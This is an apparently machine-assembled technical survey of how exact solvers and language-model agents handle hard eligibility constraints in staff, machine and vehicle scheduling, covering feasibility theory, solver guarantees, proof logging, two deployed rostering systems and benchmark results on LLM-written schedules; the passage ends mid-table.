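# Can language-model agents respect hard eligibility constraints in scheduling?

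## Eligibility rules, feasible schedules and what reliability means

Scheduling means deciding who or what does each job, and when. A hospital assigns nurses to shifts, a factory assigns orders to machines, and a delivery firm assigns customers to vehicle routes. An eligibility constraint is a rule that limits which workers, machines or vehicles may do a given job. For example, only a licensed engineer may repair a gas boiler, and only a machine with the right tooling can cut a given part. A single ineligible assignment makes the whole schedule invalid, and sending an unlicensed worker to repair a boiler may also be illegal and dangerous.

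Research on computer-assisted staff scheduling goes back to the 1950s. One of its main tools is the exact solver, a program that searches systematically and can prove that a schedule is optimal or that no schedule satisfies the rules. Language models, which learn from large bodies of text to answer requests in ordinary words, are more convenient because a planner can describe the staff and the work in a paragraph and get a schedule back. A model can also act as an agent, calling software tools over many steps and entering the schedule in a live system. An agent is end-to-end if nothing outside the model enforces the rules. A hybrid system pairs the model with a solver or another program that enforces them. Whether either kind of system can follow an eligibility rule every time, rather than most of the time, depends on distinctions much older than language models.

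### Schedules, constraints and eligible sets

Scheduling theorists write the set of machines that may do job j as M_j. Lee, Leung and Pinedo call it the job's eligible set in *Scheduling jobs with equal processing times subject to machine eligibility constraints*, while *Parallel Machine Scheduling with a Single Resource per Job* (2018) uses the term "processing set restrictions". Hermelin, Itzhaki and colleagues (2022) define feasible schedules for jobs with fixed time slots in *Hardness of Interval Scheduling on Unrelated Machines*. In their definition, a schedule is a function σ that maps each job to a machine or to the symbol ⊥, which means that no machine does the job. The schedule is feasible if every job assigned to a machine goes to one in its M_j and no two jobs on the same machine overlap in time.

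Their version allows jobs to be dropped, because the aim is to collect as much value as possible from the jobs that fit. A hospital ward has less freedom, so a stricter definition is more useful, in which a feasible schedule is complete and breaks no hard constraint. A hard constraint is a rule that a valid schedule may never break, whereas breaking a soft constraint only adds to a total penalty that the planner tries to keep low.

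Nurse rostering has both hard constraints and soft ones, which a schedule can break at a penalty. *Second International Nurse Rostering Competition (INRC-II)* (Ceschia, Dang and colleagues, 2015) sets four hard constraints, including that a nurse must have the skill the shift requires. Assigning a nurse to a shift she asked to avoid adds ten penalty points. One attribute can also produce both kinds of rule. In *A branch-and-price approach for the nurse rostering problem with multiple units* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2023), a nurse without a unit's required skill cannot work there, while a nurse with the required skill but not the preferred one can, at a penalty.

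The same rule can also be soft in one place and hard in another. In the competition, a schedule is penalized for each shift request it doesn't meet, but the hospital in *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (2025) treats shift requests mainly as hard constraints. The people who run the ward decide which requests are hard, and a system has to get that decision from them, because a note that Mary would rather not work on Tuesday night doesn't make clear whether her request is hard or soft.

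Factories and vehicle fleets have the same structure. *Solving Parallel Machine Scheduling With Precedences and Cumulative Resource Constraints With Calendars* (2025) takes its problem from a real plant, where each job can run only on a subset of the machines and its running time depends on the machine. In vehicle routing, this kind of restriction is usually called site dependency. Penna, Subramanian and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Hybrid Heuristic for a Broad Class of Vehicle Routing Problems* that it typically arises when only vehicles with particular characteristics can enter a customer's site. For example, a long truck may not fit in a narrow yard. *Robust optimization of a broad class of heterogeneous vehicle routing problems* (2018) gives each customer i a permitted subset K_i of the vehicle types, which plays the same role as M_j.

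A planner often has to derive M_j from other records. In *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation*, Leigh, Letsios and colleagues (2025) worked with a company that sells software to utilities. Each job needs certain instruments, and each operator is qualified to use certain instruments. For example, if a maintenance visit needs a car, the operator needs a driving licence. An operator is eligible for a job if they are qualified to use every instrument it needs. The printed formula reverses the inclusion, evidently by mistake, and read literally it would make an operator with no qualifications eligible for every job. If a mistake like this gets into the formal model (the variables, constraints and objective that a solver receives), even a solver with no bugs can return ineligible assignments. A checker, a separate program that tests a schedule against every hard constraint, should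 therefore work from the source data and not from the formal model.

### Three visits and three people

Suppose a firm has three home visits to staff in one shift, and each person does one visit. The eligibility table is as follows.

| Visit | Ana | Ben | Cho |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (gas) | yes | no | no |
| 2 (electrical) | yes | yes | no |
| 3 (general) | yes | yes | yes |

Only one of the six ways to assign three visits to three different people is feasible. Ana is the only person who can take visit 1, which leaves only Ben for visit 2 and Cho for visit 3.

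Now suppose the planner starts with visit 2 and picks Ana, the first eligible name in the row. The table permits this, and the schedule breaks no rule yet, but nobody is left for visit 1. A partial schedule is a dead end if it breaks no rule yet but cannot be completed without breaking one. Giving visit 3 to Ana or Ben first also creates a dead end, so three of the six pairings that the table permits are mistakes as a first choice. A mask, which filters out forbidden choices before a model picks its next step, allows all three if it checks only the table. A runtime shield, a program between an agent and the live system that blocks or replaces rule-breaking actions, has to look ahead to stop them.

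Assigning Ana to visit 2 leads to a dead end only because coverage is a hard constraint here. In the model of Hu and colleagues, a missing nurse adds a penalty, so the same assignment would lead to a feasible schedule with a high penalty.

### Easy to check, sometimes hard to find

Checking eligibility in a finished schedule means reading one table entry for each assignment, at its row and column. A schedule with 1,000 assignments takes 1,000 lookups, however hard it was to construct.

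How hard it is to find a feasible schedule depends on what the problem includes besides eligibility rules. When each person does at most one visit in a single shift, the problem is bipartite matching. Visits form one side of a graph and people the other, with a line for every permitted pairing. A full assignment is a choice of lines that gives every visit one person and no person more than one visit. Philip Hall proved in 1935 that a full assignment exists if and only if, for every set of visits, the number of people who can do at least one of them is at least the number of visits in the set.

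The example passes with no slack because visit 1 has one possible person, visits 1 and 2 have two between them, and all three visits have three. If Ben calls in sick, visits 1 and 2 have only Ana between them, so no feasible schedule exists. Identifying this group also explains the problem to a manager, who can then find another electrician or postpone one of the two visits.

Twenty visits make more than a million groups, but a program does not need to check them all. A standard method adds one visit at a time and changes earlier assignments when necessary. In the dead end, Ana is on visit 2, but visit 1 needs her. Ben is free and can take visit 2, so Ana moves to visit 1 and Ben replaces her. Cho then takes visit 3. When no such chain of swaps exists, the visits the search has reached form a group that fails Hall's condition. The method is fast because its work grows at most in proportion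 to the number of visits times the number of permitted pairings.

Some more complex problems are still easy to solve. If Ana can do two visits, the planner can enter her twice. For equal-length jobs on parallel machines, Lee and colleagues give algorithms that minimise the finishing time, whichever machines each job is eligible for. These algorithms run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

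Most realistic additions make the problem NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for a huge class of problems for which nobody has found any. Unequal job lengths are enough. Deciding whether a set of jobs can be split between two workers so that both work equally long is a textbook case, even when both are eligible for every job. When jobs have fixed time slots, the eligibility rules themselves make the problem hard. Choosing the most valuable set of jobs for a group of identical machines, with no overlaps on any machine, takes polynomial time if every machine can do every job. It becomes strongly NP-hard if each job has its own set of eligible machines, a result that Hermelin and colleagues credit to Arkin and Silverberg in 1987. The known method takes on the order of m·n^(m+1) steps for n jobs and m machines. For 100 jobs that is about 300 million steps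 on three machines and about 10^23 on ten, and Hermelin and colleagues proved that the number of machines probably cannot be removed from the exponent.

Rest-break rules can also make scheduling harder. Finding the fewest machines that cover a set of fixed jobs can be done in polynomial time, but *Scheduling with Mandatory Breaks* (2026) shows that the problem becomes NP-hard when every machine needs an idle interval of a set length. Vehicle routing, which also involves the order of visits, is NP-hard even with identical vehicles. Many variants of nurse rostering are NP-hard too.

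NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many practical instances are easier. Penna and colleagues noted in 2018 that exact methods consistently solved routing problems with 75 customers in a few minutes. A program may still run out of time on a hard instance, and then it matters whether it returns nothing or a schedule that breaks a rule.

### Reliability in numbers

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. For eligibility, a failure is a live schedule with at least one ineligible assignment. The operating conditions include the number of jobs, the number of people eligible for each job, and the format in which the system receives the rules. If someone changes the model or the prompt, the existing evidence no longer supports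 the claim and the system needs new tests.

Scheduling benchmarks mostly report the feasibility rate, which is the share of test problems for which a system returns a feasible schedule, and the optimality gap, which is how much worse a feasible schedule is than the best known one, in percent. Neither measures eligibility separately from other constraints. A schedule in which everyone has the right skills still counts as infeasible if one nurse goes from a night shift straight to an early one. The share of problems solved without an eligibility breach is therefore at least as high as the feasibility rate. Eligibility breaches are easy to count separately, and the validator that Ceschia and colleagues supplied prints the number of required-skill breaches on its own line.

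Averaging can also hide serious failures, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and catastrophically 1% of the time could still score well. For this reason, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves rule violations out of its overall reliability score. The study tested 15 models, released over about two years up to mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. Overall reliability improved only a little over that period, although the newest models broke the customer-service rules markedly less often. None of the tasks involved scheduling, so these results are only suggestive for scheduling agents.

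Small error rates matter more in longer schedules. If each assignment is ineligible with probability e, independently of the others, a schedule of N assignments has no ineligible assignments with probability (1 − e)^N. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives this formula for any chain of steps that must all succeed, along with the bound exp(−eN), which is very close when e is small. The instances of Ceschia and colleagues range from 30 nurses over four weeks to 120 nurses over eight. At five shifts a week for each nurse, that is 600 to 4,800 assignments.

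| Error rate per assignment | N = 600 | N = 1,000 | N = 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% clean | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 55% | 37% | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 94% | 90% | 62% |
| 0.001% | 99.4% | 99% | 95% |

A system that gets 99.9% of its assignments right produces an error-free schedule of 1,000 assignments only about 37% of the time. To do so 99% of the time, it could make only about one error per 100,000 assignments.

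Independence is a strong assumption, and real errors can depart from it in either direction. Errors may cluster in a few schedules and leave the rest clean. At e = 0.1% a schedule of 1,000 assignments contains one breach on average, but if a system misreads one person's qualifications in every tenth schedule and makes ten breaches each time, 90% of its schedules are clean. Or the risk may climb as the schedule fills up, because fewer eligible people remain free for the last jobs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the formula as a baseline and replaces the constant e with the chance that the first failure comes at step t, given none before. It also collects evidence that one mistake makes another more likely. In one coding system, edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. This matters less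 for producing a clean schedule, which the first breach already rules out, than for repairing a flawed one. In the paper's illustrative model, each step introduces an error with probability 3%, and an uncorrected error becomes irreversible with probability 5% at each step. Raising the chance of correction per step from zero to 25% lifts survival over 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6.

A long task does not guarantee failure either. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that completed a million-step disk-moving puzzle without errors. Its developers first estimated the error rate per step from a random sample of steps, and found that it changed little as they added disks. However, the puzzle's rules are the same at every step, while a schedule leaves fewer options as it fills.

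The chance of at least one failure grows with repeated runs, as it does with task length. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) distinguishes the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds from the chance that all k do, using 507 business tasks with 20 attempts each. A system that succeeds 90% of the time will almost certainly produce at least one correct schedule in eight weeks, but it will get all eight right only 43% of the time. The chance of at least one success is useful to a scheduler only if a checker can identify the successful attempt.

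Testing cannot show that the failure rate is zero. If each schedule fails with probability p, the probability of no failures in n independent test schedules is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so n tests without a failure support only the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Medical researchers have long used this "rule of three" for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and also considers how thorough the detection methods were. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it.

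A scheduler that passes 1,000 tests without a breach could still have a failure rate of 0.3%. At that rate, a firm that issues one schedule a day has about a one-in-three chance of going a full year without a breach. To claim fewer than one bad schedule in 10,000, the firm needs about 30,000 clean tests on problems like those it will face. It can avoid this limit by using a verified solver, which is either itself proved correct or attaches to each answer a proof that another program can check. It can also run the table lookup on every schedule before issuing it.

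## How exact solvers enforce eligibility

A planner using an exact solver can make ineligible assignments impossible to express by including variables in the formal model only for the pairs that the eligibility table permits. Each variable x_ij equals 1 if worker i does job j and 0 otherwise. For the firm with three visits, where i is A, B or C for Ana, Ben or Cho, the model needs six variables instead of nine.

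| Rule | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Someone does visit 1 | x_A1 = 1 |
| Someone does visit 2 | x_A2 + x_B2 = 1 |
| Someone does visit 3 | x_A3 + x_B3 + x_C3 = 1 |
| Ana does at most one visit | x_A1 + x_A2 + x_A3 ≤ 1 |
| Ben does at most one visit | x_B2 + x_B3 ≤ 1 |
| Cho does at most one visit | x_C3 ≤ 1 |

The solver cannot send Cho to the gas visit because the variable x_C1 does not exist. A modeller can also create all nine variables and force three of them to zero. *Bi-Objective Receding-Horizon Scheduling of Nurses and Hospital Service Robots* (Ghorbani-Moghadam and Khalili-Amirabadi, 2026) does this for robots by capping the variable for each robot and service at a table entry that is 0 when the robot lacks the capability. *A General Framework for Physician Rostering Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Meier, Boeckmann and Thielen, 2025) lists the duties for which each physician has every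 required qualification and no excluded one, and forbids all others. A cardiology department uses this system every day.

Constraint programming is more convenient when jobs have lengths and start times. An interval is a block of time with a start, a length and an end, and an optional interval also has a yes/no variable for whether it appears in the schedule. In a flexible job shop, a factory where each operation can run on any of several machines, *High-Multiplicity Flexible Job Shops* (2026) gives each operation one optional interval per eligible machine. Exactly one must be present, and no two present intervals on the same machine may overlap. The three visits would need one interval for visit 1, two for visit 2 and three for visit 3. Ana could now do visits 1 and 2 one after the other, if the shift is long enough.

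*Advanced Modeling*, a chapter of Dominik Krupke's guide to Google's free solver CP-SAT, recommends plain yes/no variables instead of intervals for problems with a fixed number of slots, such as most staff rosters. A solver that accepts only true/false variables can handle eligibility too. *Solving Distributed Flexible Job Shop Scheduling Problem Using SAT* (2026) lists each operation's eligible machines from fastest to slowest and gives each position a variable that is true if the chosen machine is there or later in the list. The last true variable marks the chosen machine. Ineligible machines are left off the list, so the solver cannot choose them.

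### From constraints to an answer

The solver first works out which assignments the constraints force, a step known as constraint propagation. In the example, x_A1 must be 1, so Ana's limit sets x_A2 and x_A3 to 0. Only Ben can then take visit 2, and his limit rules him out for visit 3, which goes to Cho. The solver finds the only feasible schedule without guessing, so it never reaches the dead end in which Ana takes visit 2.

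When propagation alone doesn't settle the schedule, the solver has to guess. Suppose the firm has three electrical visits, and Ana and Ben, its only electricians, can each do at most one. Every visit has two candidates, so no single constraint forces an assignment. If the solver guesses that Ana does visit 1, her limit rules her out of the other two, and Ben must do both, which his own limit forbids. The solver traces this contradiction back to the guess and adds a constraint, called a learned clause, that Ana does not do visit 1. Ben must therefore do visit 1, and his limit leaves the other two visits to Ana, which exceeds hers. This second contradiction does not depend on any guess, so no feasible schedule exists.

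In a large problem, a learned clause usually rules out a combination of several assignments. The clause holds for the rest of the search, so the solver does not repeat the same conflict when it rearranges unrelated jobs. *How does it work?*, another chapter of Krupke's guide, explains that CP-SAT translates a problem into such clauses only as the search needs them. CP-SAT also simplifies the formal model before the search and runs several search strategies at once, which share their results.

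To find the best schedule, the solver uses branch-and-bound. Suppose the firm wants to minimise driving time. The solver first allows fractions, such as half of Ana on each of two visits, which makes the problem much easier. The fractional answer is at least as good as any real schedule, so its driving time is a lower bound. The solver then picks a fractional variable, sets it to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, and computes a bound for each. If it already has a schedule with 100 minutes of driving and one branch has a bound of 104, it can discard that branch without exploring it. When no remaining branch has a bound below 100, the 100-minute schedule is optimal.

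### What each status promises

A solver returns a status along with any schedule it has found. Google's *CP-SAT 求解器*, the Chinese edition of its solver documentation, lists the four statuses below and a fifth for formal models that fail validation.

| Status | What the solver has established | Schedule returned? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The schedule meets every hard constraint and no other schedule scores better | Yes |
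| Feasible | The schedule meets every hard constraint, but a better one may exist | Yes |
| Infeasible | No schedule meets every hard constraint | No |
| Unknown | Nothing yet: no schedule found and no proof that none exists | No |

Stopping a solver early can therefore leave the planner with a worse schedule or none at all, but it does not make an ineligible assignment more likely. *High-Multiplicity Flexible Job Shops* follows this logic in its benchmark. CP-SAT had 300 seconds per case, and if it found no schedule, the result was left blank rather than filled in with a schedule from another method.

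"Infeasible" and "unknown" are easy to confuse, especially in software built around a solver. *Development and operational deployment of a staff rostering system using mathematical optimisation* (Kobayashi, Matsumura and Moriguchi, 2026) describes a program for a Japanese water utility that switches to a fallback whenever CP-SAT returns neither an optimal nor a feasible roster. This includes time-outs and invalid formal models, and the developers warn that an invalid model is no evidence that the work rules conflict. Proving that no solution exists can also be much harder than finding one. In Krupke's tests on packing rectangles into a container, CP-SAT was good at finding packings but proved no case infeasible within 90 seconds, so a planner with an impossible set of rules may see only "unknown".

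### Explaining why no schedule exists

"Infeasible" on its own does not help a planner decide what to change. A minimal conflicting set does: it is a group of constraints that cannot all hold, although they can if any one of them is removed. Suppose Ben is ill, and the formal model has all nine variables, with each qualification rule and each absence as a separate constraint. One minimal conflicting set is:

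- someone does visit 1
- someone does visit 2
- Ana does at most one visit
- Ben is absent
- Cho is not qualified for gas work
- Cho is not qualified for electrical work

Changing any item the firm controls might resolve the conflict, so the firm could postpone a visit, find another electrician, or pay Ana to do two visits. The last two items are legal requirements that the firm cannot waive. Even if it could waive one and let Cho do the electrical visit, it would still have two people for three visits, which is a second conflict. The planner has to run the solver again after each change to check for other conflicts.

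The more compact encoding gives a less useful explanation of infeasibility. It has no variables for forbidden pairs, so the conflicting set contains only the first three constraints and omits Ben's absence, the one thing that changed. A firm can use the compact formal model to produce schedules and the longer one only when the compact one is infeasible, to explain the conflict.

To find a minimal set of conflicting constraints, the modeller gives each constraint an on/off switch and has the solver assume that all the switches are on. CPMpy, a Python library for constraint models, can pass these assumptions to CP-SAT. If the problem is infeasible, the solver can return a group of switches whose constraints conflict. The group may include unnecessary constraints, so a program removes one constraint at a time, solves again, and leaves it out if the rest still conflict. If a run times out, the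 program has to keep that constraint, and the final set may not be minimal.

### Problem size and time limits

Recent results for exact solvers range from complete success to large gaps, depending on the problem. In *Exact SAT and Constraint Programming for Job Shop Scheduling* (2026), a SAT solver and a constraint-programming solver each proved optimality on all 35 benchmark problems with a cap on power use, and constraint programming consistently needed less computation. The researchers describe the instances as relatively small and leave machine eligibility for future work, so the result concerns feasibility in general rather than eligibility in particular.

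*Fragment-Free Constraint Programming for the Preemptive Flexible Job Shop Scheduling Problem* (2026) models eligibility where a machine may interrupt one operation to run another. The formal model has an optional interval for each eligible machine, but most of its size comes from the rule that a machine cannot do more work than time allows. If a machine has E eligible operations, the model checks on the order of E² time windows and adds up to E workloads in each. The median benchmark instance needs about 120,000 terms and the largest 74 million. Because the count grows roughly with E³, halving a machine's eligible operations cuts its number of terms to about an eighth. Strict eligibility rules can therefore make a formal model smaller, even though they leave fewer feasible schedules.

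Routing is harder for a general solver such as CP-SAT. *Advanced Modeling* reports tests in which one vehicle had to visit every stop by the shortest route, with a 90-second limit. CP-SAT came within 1% of a proved optimum on every instance of up to 144 stops. The gap between its best route and its lower bound was 3% at 299 stops, 19% at 318 and 35% at 439. All of these routes were valid, so larger size reduced quality but not feasibility. Krupke notes that mixed-integer solvers, which rely more heavily on the fractional bounds described above, easily beat these results. The tests had no eligibility rules because there was only one vehicle.

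Kobayashi and colleagues recently planned rosters for 14 staff at a utility over 245 days, using one formal model with 20,968 variables and 51,897 linear constraints. CP-SAT found a roster and proved it optimal in about 177 seconds on a laptop processor. This is weak evidence of how long solving would take for hospital wards with many skills, because the utility trains its staff to do all of the department's tasks. Its eligibility rules mostly concern employment dates and the days on which part-time staff may work.

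### Where the guarantee stops

A feasible status means that the schedule satisfies the formal model the solver received, assuming that the solver's arithmetic and code are correct. Mixed-integer solvers use rounded decimal arithmetic, and *Optimization Status Codes*, part of the documentation for the widely used commercial solver Gurobi, defines even "optimal" as subject to tolerances. By default, Gurobi accepts a yes/no variable as 0 if it is within 0.00001 of 0. If a model limits the minutes a worker spends on a job to 1,000,000·x_ij, where x_ij is the yes/no variable for that assignment, then x_ij = 0.00001 allows ten minutes of work by someone the solver counts as unassigned. Ghorbani-Moghadam and Khalili-Amirabadi recommend choosing such constants from the actual staffing requirements rather than using one huge number. *RPX* (2026), a system for certifying that two optimisation models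 are related as claimed, notes that exact arithmetic can contradict a solver's status near these tolerances. CP-SAT works only with whole numbers. In any solver, leaving out the variables for ineligible worker-job pairs prevents tolerances from allowing ineligible assignments.

Bugs can also cause failures. Manrique and Szeider (2026) point out in *LeanCSP* that solvers are complex programs that change constantly and may contain errors. They also show how a modeller can introduce an error while trying to speed up the search. Their example divides the numbers from 1 to n into groups so that no group contains two numbers and their sum. They added a plausible constraint meant to skip equivalent solutions. With this constraint, the solver gave the right yes-or-no answer for every n up to 12 but the wrong one at 13, so tests on smaller cases would have missed the error.

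In scheduling, it is easy to treat workers or factories as interchangeable when eligibility rules make them different. A modeller who treats Ana and Ben as interchangeable might require Ana's visit to have the higher number, because swapping the two would fix any schedule that breaks this rule. But if Ana must do visit 1 and Ben visit 2, the added rule removes the only feasible schedule. *Solving Distributed Flexible Job Shop Scheduling Problem Using SAT* similarly restricts the first job to factory 1, the second to factory 1 or 2, and so on. That is safe while the factories are interchangeable, but not if some jobs can run only in certain factories. These errors cause a solver to miss valid schedules, but they do not let ineligible ones through.

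A solver can report a schedule as optimal even when it contains ineligible assignments, because the data are wrong or a rule is missing. For example, if a licence has expired and the staff record does not show it, the solver can assign the unlicensed worker. Ghorbani-Moghadam and Khalili-Amirabadi describe a missing rule in their own formal model, which lets any nurse on a ward supervise the ward's robots. They say that if supervision needs special training, the model must include a table of trained nurses before clinical use. A language model can also leave out a rule when it writes the formal model.

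A formal model can also produce schedules that are each optimal but break a rule when joined. Kobayashi and colleagues solved eight months separately and found an optimal schedule for each. A week that straddled two months was incomplete in both, so neither run applied the weekly rule on days off. When they joined the months, they found 16 cases in which an employee had three days off in a week instead of two.

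### Three meanings of "verified"

When developers call a schedule or a solver verified, they may mean that a program put the schedule's values into every constraint and tested whether each one holds. The water utility's system does a limited version of this by recounting days off for every full week after each successful run. Such a check cannot confirm that no valid schedule exists, because there is then no schedule to check, and it cannot confirm that a given schedule is the best possible.

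A solver can support a claim of infeasibility or optimality by logging a proof, a list of reasoning steps that a much simpler program then checks. VeriPB is a proof format and checker for constraints on sums of yes/no variables. As *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) explains, each step derives a new constraint from earlier ones until the proof reaches the impossible statement 0 ≥ 1. If Ben is ill, the proof that the three visits cannot all be scheduled is short. Visit 1 requires x_A1 ≥ 1 and visit 2 requires x_A2 ≥ 1, which add up to x_A1 + x_A2 ≥ 2. Ana's limit is x_A1 + x_A2 ≤ 1, and combining the two gives 0 ≥ 1. Proofs of optimality work similarly, as *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving* (2025) describes. Once the solver has a schedule that costs 100, it adds to the log the constraint that the cost is below 100, and reaching 0 ≥ 1 proves that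 no cheaper schedule exists.

Proof logging is becoming practical for solvers in everyday use. According to the Glasgow Constraint Solver's entry in *Proceedings of the 2022 XCSP3 Competition* (2022), the solver can log a proof for any problem it solves, but its developer had not particularly optimised it for speed. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents modified clingo, the solver behind the nurse scheduler at the University of Yamanashi Hospital, so that it writes proofs in its default configuration. Solving and writing the proof together took about 1.16 times the normal solving time. Two checkers, both proved correct, accepted every proof in a large set of benchmarks. The modified clingo still rejects some configurations, and the hospital's published experiments used an earlier version with different search settings, so the result may not apply directly to the hospital's scheduler.

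A logged proof covers only the solver's run on one input. It also usually concerns the low-level constraints the solver used, which may differ from the problem as the modeller wrote it. *PBLean* (2026) addresses this difference in Lean, a proof checker, by combining a VeriPB proof with a proof that the low-level constraints represent the original problem correctly. Manrique and Szeider extend the approach to a library of more than 40 types of constraint. Checking took at most a few minutes on their largest instances, which were mathematical puzzles rather than rosters.

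A solver is verified in the strictest sense if its developers have proved it correct on every input. Manrique and Szeider say this makes solvers slower, and the examples they cite date from 2012 and 2019. Checkers are easier to prove correct because they are small, and most recent work has focused on verifying them. The table lookup is enough to check a returned schedule for eligibility alone. Logged proofs are more valuable when the solver reports that no schedule exists and the firm is about to cancel work as a result.

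### Two rostering systems and their users

Since May 2026, the Water Purification Office in Suita City, Osaka Prefecture, has used the system that Kobayashi and colleagues describe. The office needs at least six people at work each day, and exactly six on weekends and holidays. Two of them go to a branch office, and at least one manager stays at the main office. CP-SAT cannot assign people to dates outside their employment, because the formal model fixes the variables for those dates at zero. The staff member who prepares the roster estimates that the work now takes about 2–3 hours a month, down from 12–18. Most of the remaining time goes to confirming and entering leave and other fixed events, showing colleagues the draft, revising it and making a final check.

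Reviewers need to know that this version of the program reads a file of requested days off but does not use it. On the day of a group meeting, the model counts most staff as working even if they have registered leave or a business trip, so a person who is away could count towards the six. Staff must also keep the holiday calendar correct, because the program does not fill in missing dates.

If CP-SAT finds no roster, the program tries again and allows only the rule on weekly days off to be relaxed, at a very high penalty. The developers tested this by moving the monthly meeting from a Thursday to a Monday. CP-SAT proved the normal problem infeasible in about 3.7 seconds. About 244 seconds later, it returned a roster in which five people had one day off instead of two in a September week with three public holidays. The roster shows the planner where the shortage falls but does not identify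 a minimal set of conflicting rules, and the developers did not investigate which rules caused the conflict.

The Yamanashi scheduler, on trial in six of the hospital's 19 wards, relaxes its rules more broadly. Of the test instances that its developers consider typical for the hospital, 60% had no schedule that met every hard constraint. A single switch then turns the hard constraints, including the minimum number of nurses from each skill group, into penalties. In the tests, staff preferences ranked above daily staffing, so the solver would leave a shift short of senior nurses before it denied a staff request. However, the switch cannot make a nurse work on a day of training or business travel, because the program never creates that option. Whether a rule survives relaxation depends on how the modeller wrote it, so a licence requirement should be enforced by never creating the assignments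 that would break it.

Head nurses still correct the schedules. The developers spent about a year generating schedules for the obstetrics and gynaecology ward, asking its head nurse what was unacceptable and adding the missing rules. They concluded that they couldn't capture everything she knew, so they built an editor in which a head nurse can change a shift, lock it, or clear part of the schedule and have clingo refill it. Nurses on the trial wards asked for fewer exhausting shift patterns and a fairer spread of night shifts and consecutive days off, and the developers have since added rules that place rest days next to leave and even out workloads. These requests concerned rules missing from the formal model, not rules that clingo broke. Neither team reports how many assignments staff changed by hand, or whether any of those assignments was ineligible.

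## Schedules written directly by a language model

A planner can skip the formal model, paste the eligibility table into a language model and ask for a schedule. The language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, based on the request and what it has written so far, and a program picks one. After "Visit 1:", a good model puts nearly all of the probability on Ana, the only person in the table who can do gas work, but leaves a little on Ben and Cho. A solver can't send Cho to the gas visit when the variable x_C1 doesn't exist, but "Cho" always stays in the language model's vocabulary.

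Developers can set the model's temperature to zero so that the program always picks the most probable token. This makes answers more repeatable but not more correct. If the model misreads the table and gives Ben the highest probability for visit 1, it will write Ben every time.

The order in which the model fills visits also matters. If it assigns Ana to visit 2 first, it has no valid choice left for visit 1. It can assign Ben or Cho, who are ineligible, give Ana a second visit, or leave the visit empty. A checker would record an eligibility, workload or coverage breach respectively, although the original mistake in each case was assigning Ana to visit 2. Counts of breaches by type are therefore an imperfect guide to what the model got wrong.

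Reasoning models write a long draft before they answer, so they have a chance to fix such mistakes. Liao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *NL ⇒ Schedule*, read the drafts that one such model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote for factory scheduling problems. The model picked out the busiest machine, started each step as early as possible, and went back to change an earlier decision when two steps overlapped. This resembles a solver's search, but unlike a solver, a language model can answer without having checked every row.

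### Two hundred problems and no solver

*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such answers are feasible. A language-model agent turned random combinations of industry, company size, region and so on into problems with names, numbers and rules. The Gurobi solver checked each problem, and if no solution existed, the agent received a minimal set of conflicting constraints and tried again, up to nine times. The researchers kept only problems for which Gurobi could prove a solution optimal, 20 in each of 10 domains.

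Six models received the text of each problem and a required output format. Each model gave one answer per problem at temperature zero, with a limit of 64,000 tokens and no solver or feedback. A separate program checked each answer for unknown names and missing fields, tested it against every rule, and recalculated the cost from the model's decisions.

GPT-5.2-pro had the highest feasibility rate, 65.0%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 64.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 and o4-mini at 50.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 49.0% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 44.5%. With 200 problems, a rate near 65% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the gap between the top two models is too small to rank them reliably. Tso and colleagues count 22 of the 1,200 attempts as infeasible because they produced no readable answer, mostly because the model had used all its tokens on the draft. Thirteen of these came from Claude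 Opus 4.6, whose rate would be about 52% without them. An empty answer is the closest equivalent here to a solver's "unknown", and it is a much smaller problem for a planner than a complete schedule with a hidden constraint violation.

The models had more trouble following all the rules than optimizing the schedule. Their feasible answers achieved 89–96% of the optimal value on average, depending on the model, but the best model was both feasible and within 0.1% of the optimum on only 30.5% of problems. In shift scheduling, 51 of the 85 feasible answers were within 0.1% of the optimum.

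Feasibility depended heavily on the domain:

| Domain | Average feasibility | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 85.0% | 65–100% |
| Production mix | 83.3% | 65–95% |
| Order fulfilment | 79.2% | 70–90% |
| Job-shop scheduling | 76.7% | 60–95% |
| Shift scheduling | 70.8% | 55–85% |
| Portfolio optimisation | 66.7% | 65–70% |
| Vehicle routing | 41.7% | 10–80% |
| Bin packing | 26.7% | 5–70% |
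| Project planning | 8.3% | 0–25% |
| Crew assignment | 0.8% | 0–5% |

A model's overall score poorly predicts its score on any one task. In vehicle routing, the three OpenAI models scored 65–80%, while the other three scored 10% each. The smallest model, o4-mini, was the best at order fulfilment and the worst at shift scheduling.

### Which rules the answers broke

The checker found 4,314 breaches, which Tso and colleagues sorted into four categories and a remainder.

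| Category | Domains | Breaches | Typical breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread problem structure | Project planning, crew assignment | 2,758 | A task gets too few periods or too few hours |
| Invented names | Bin packing | 691 | An item goes into a bin that isn't in the problem |
| Failure on a particular rule | Vehicle routing, portfolio optimisation, shift scheduling | 615 | A delivery misses its time window, or a worker gets too little rest |
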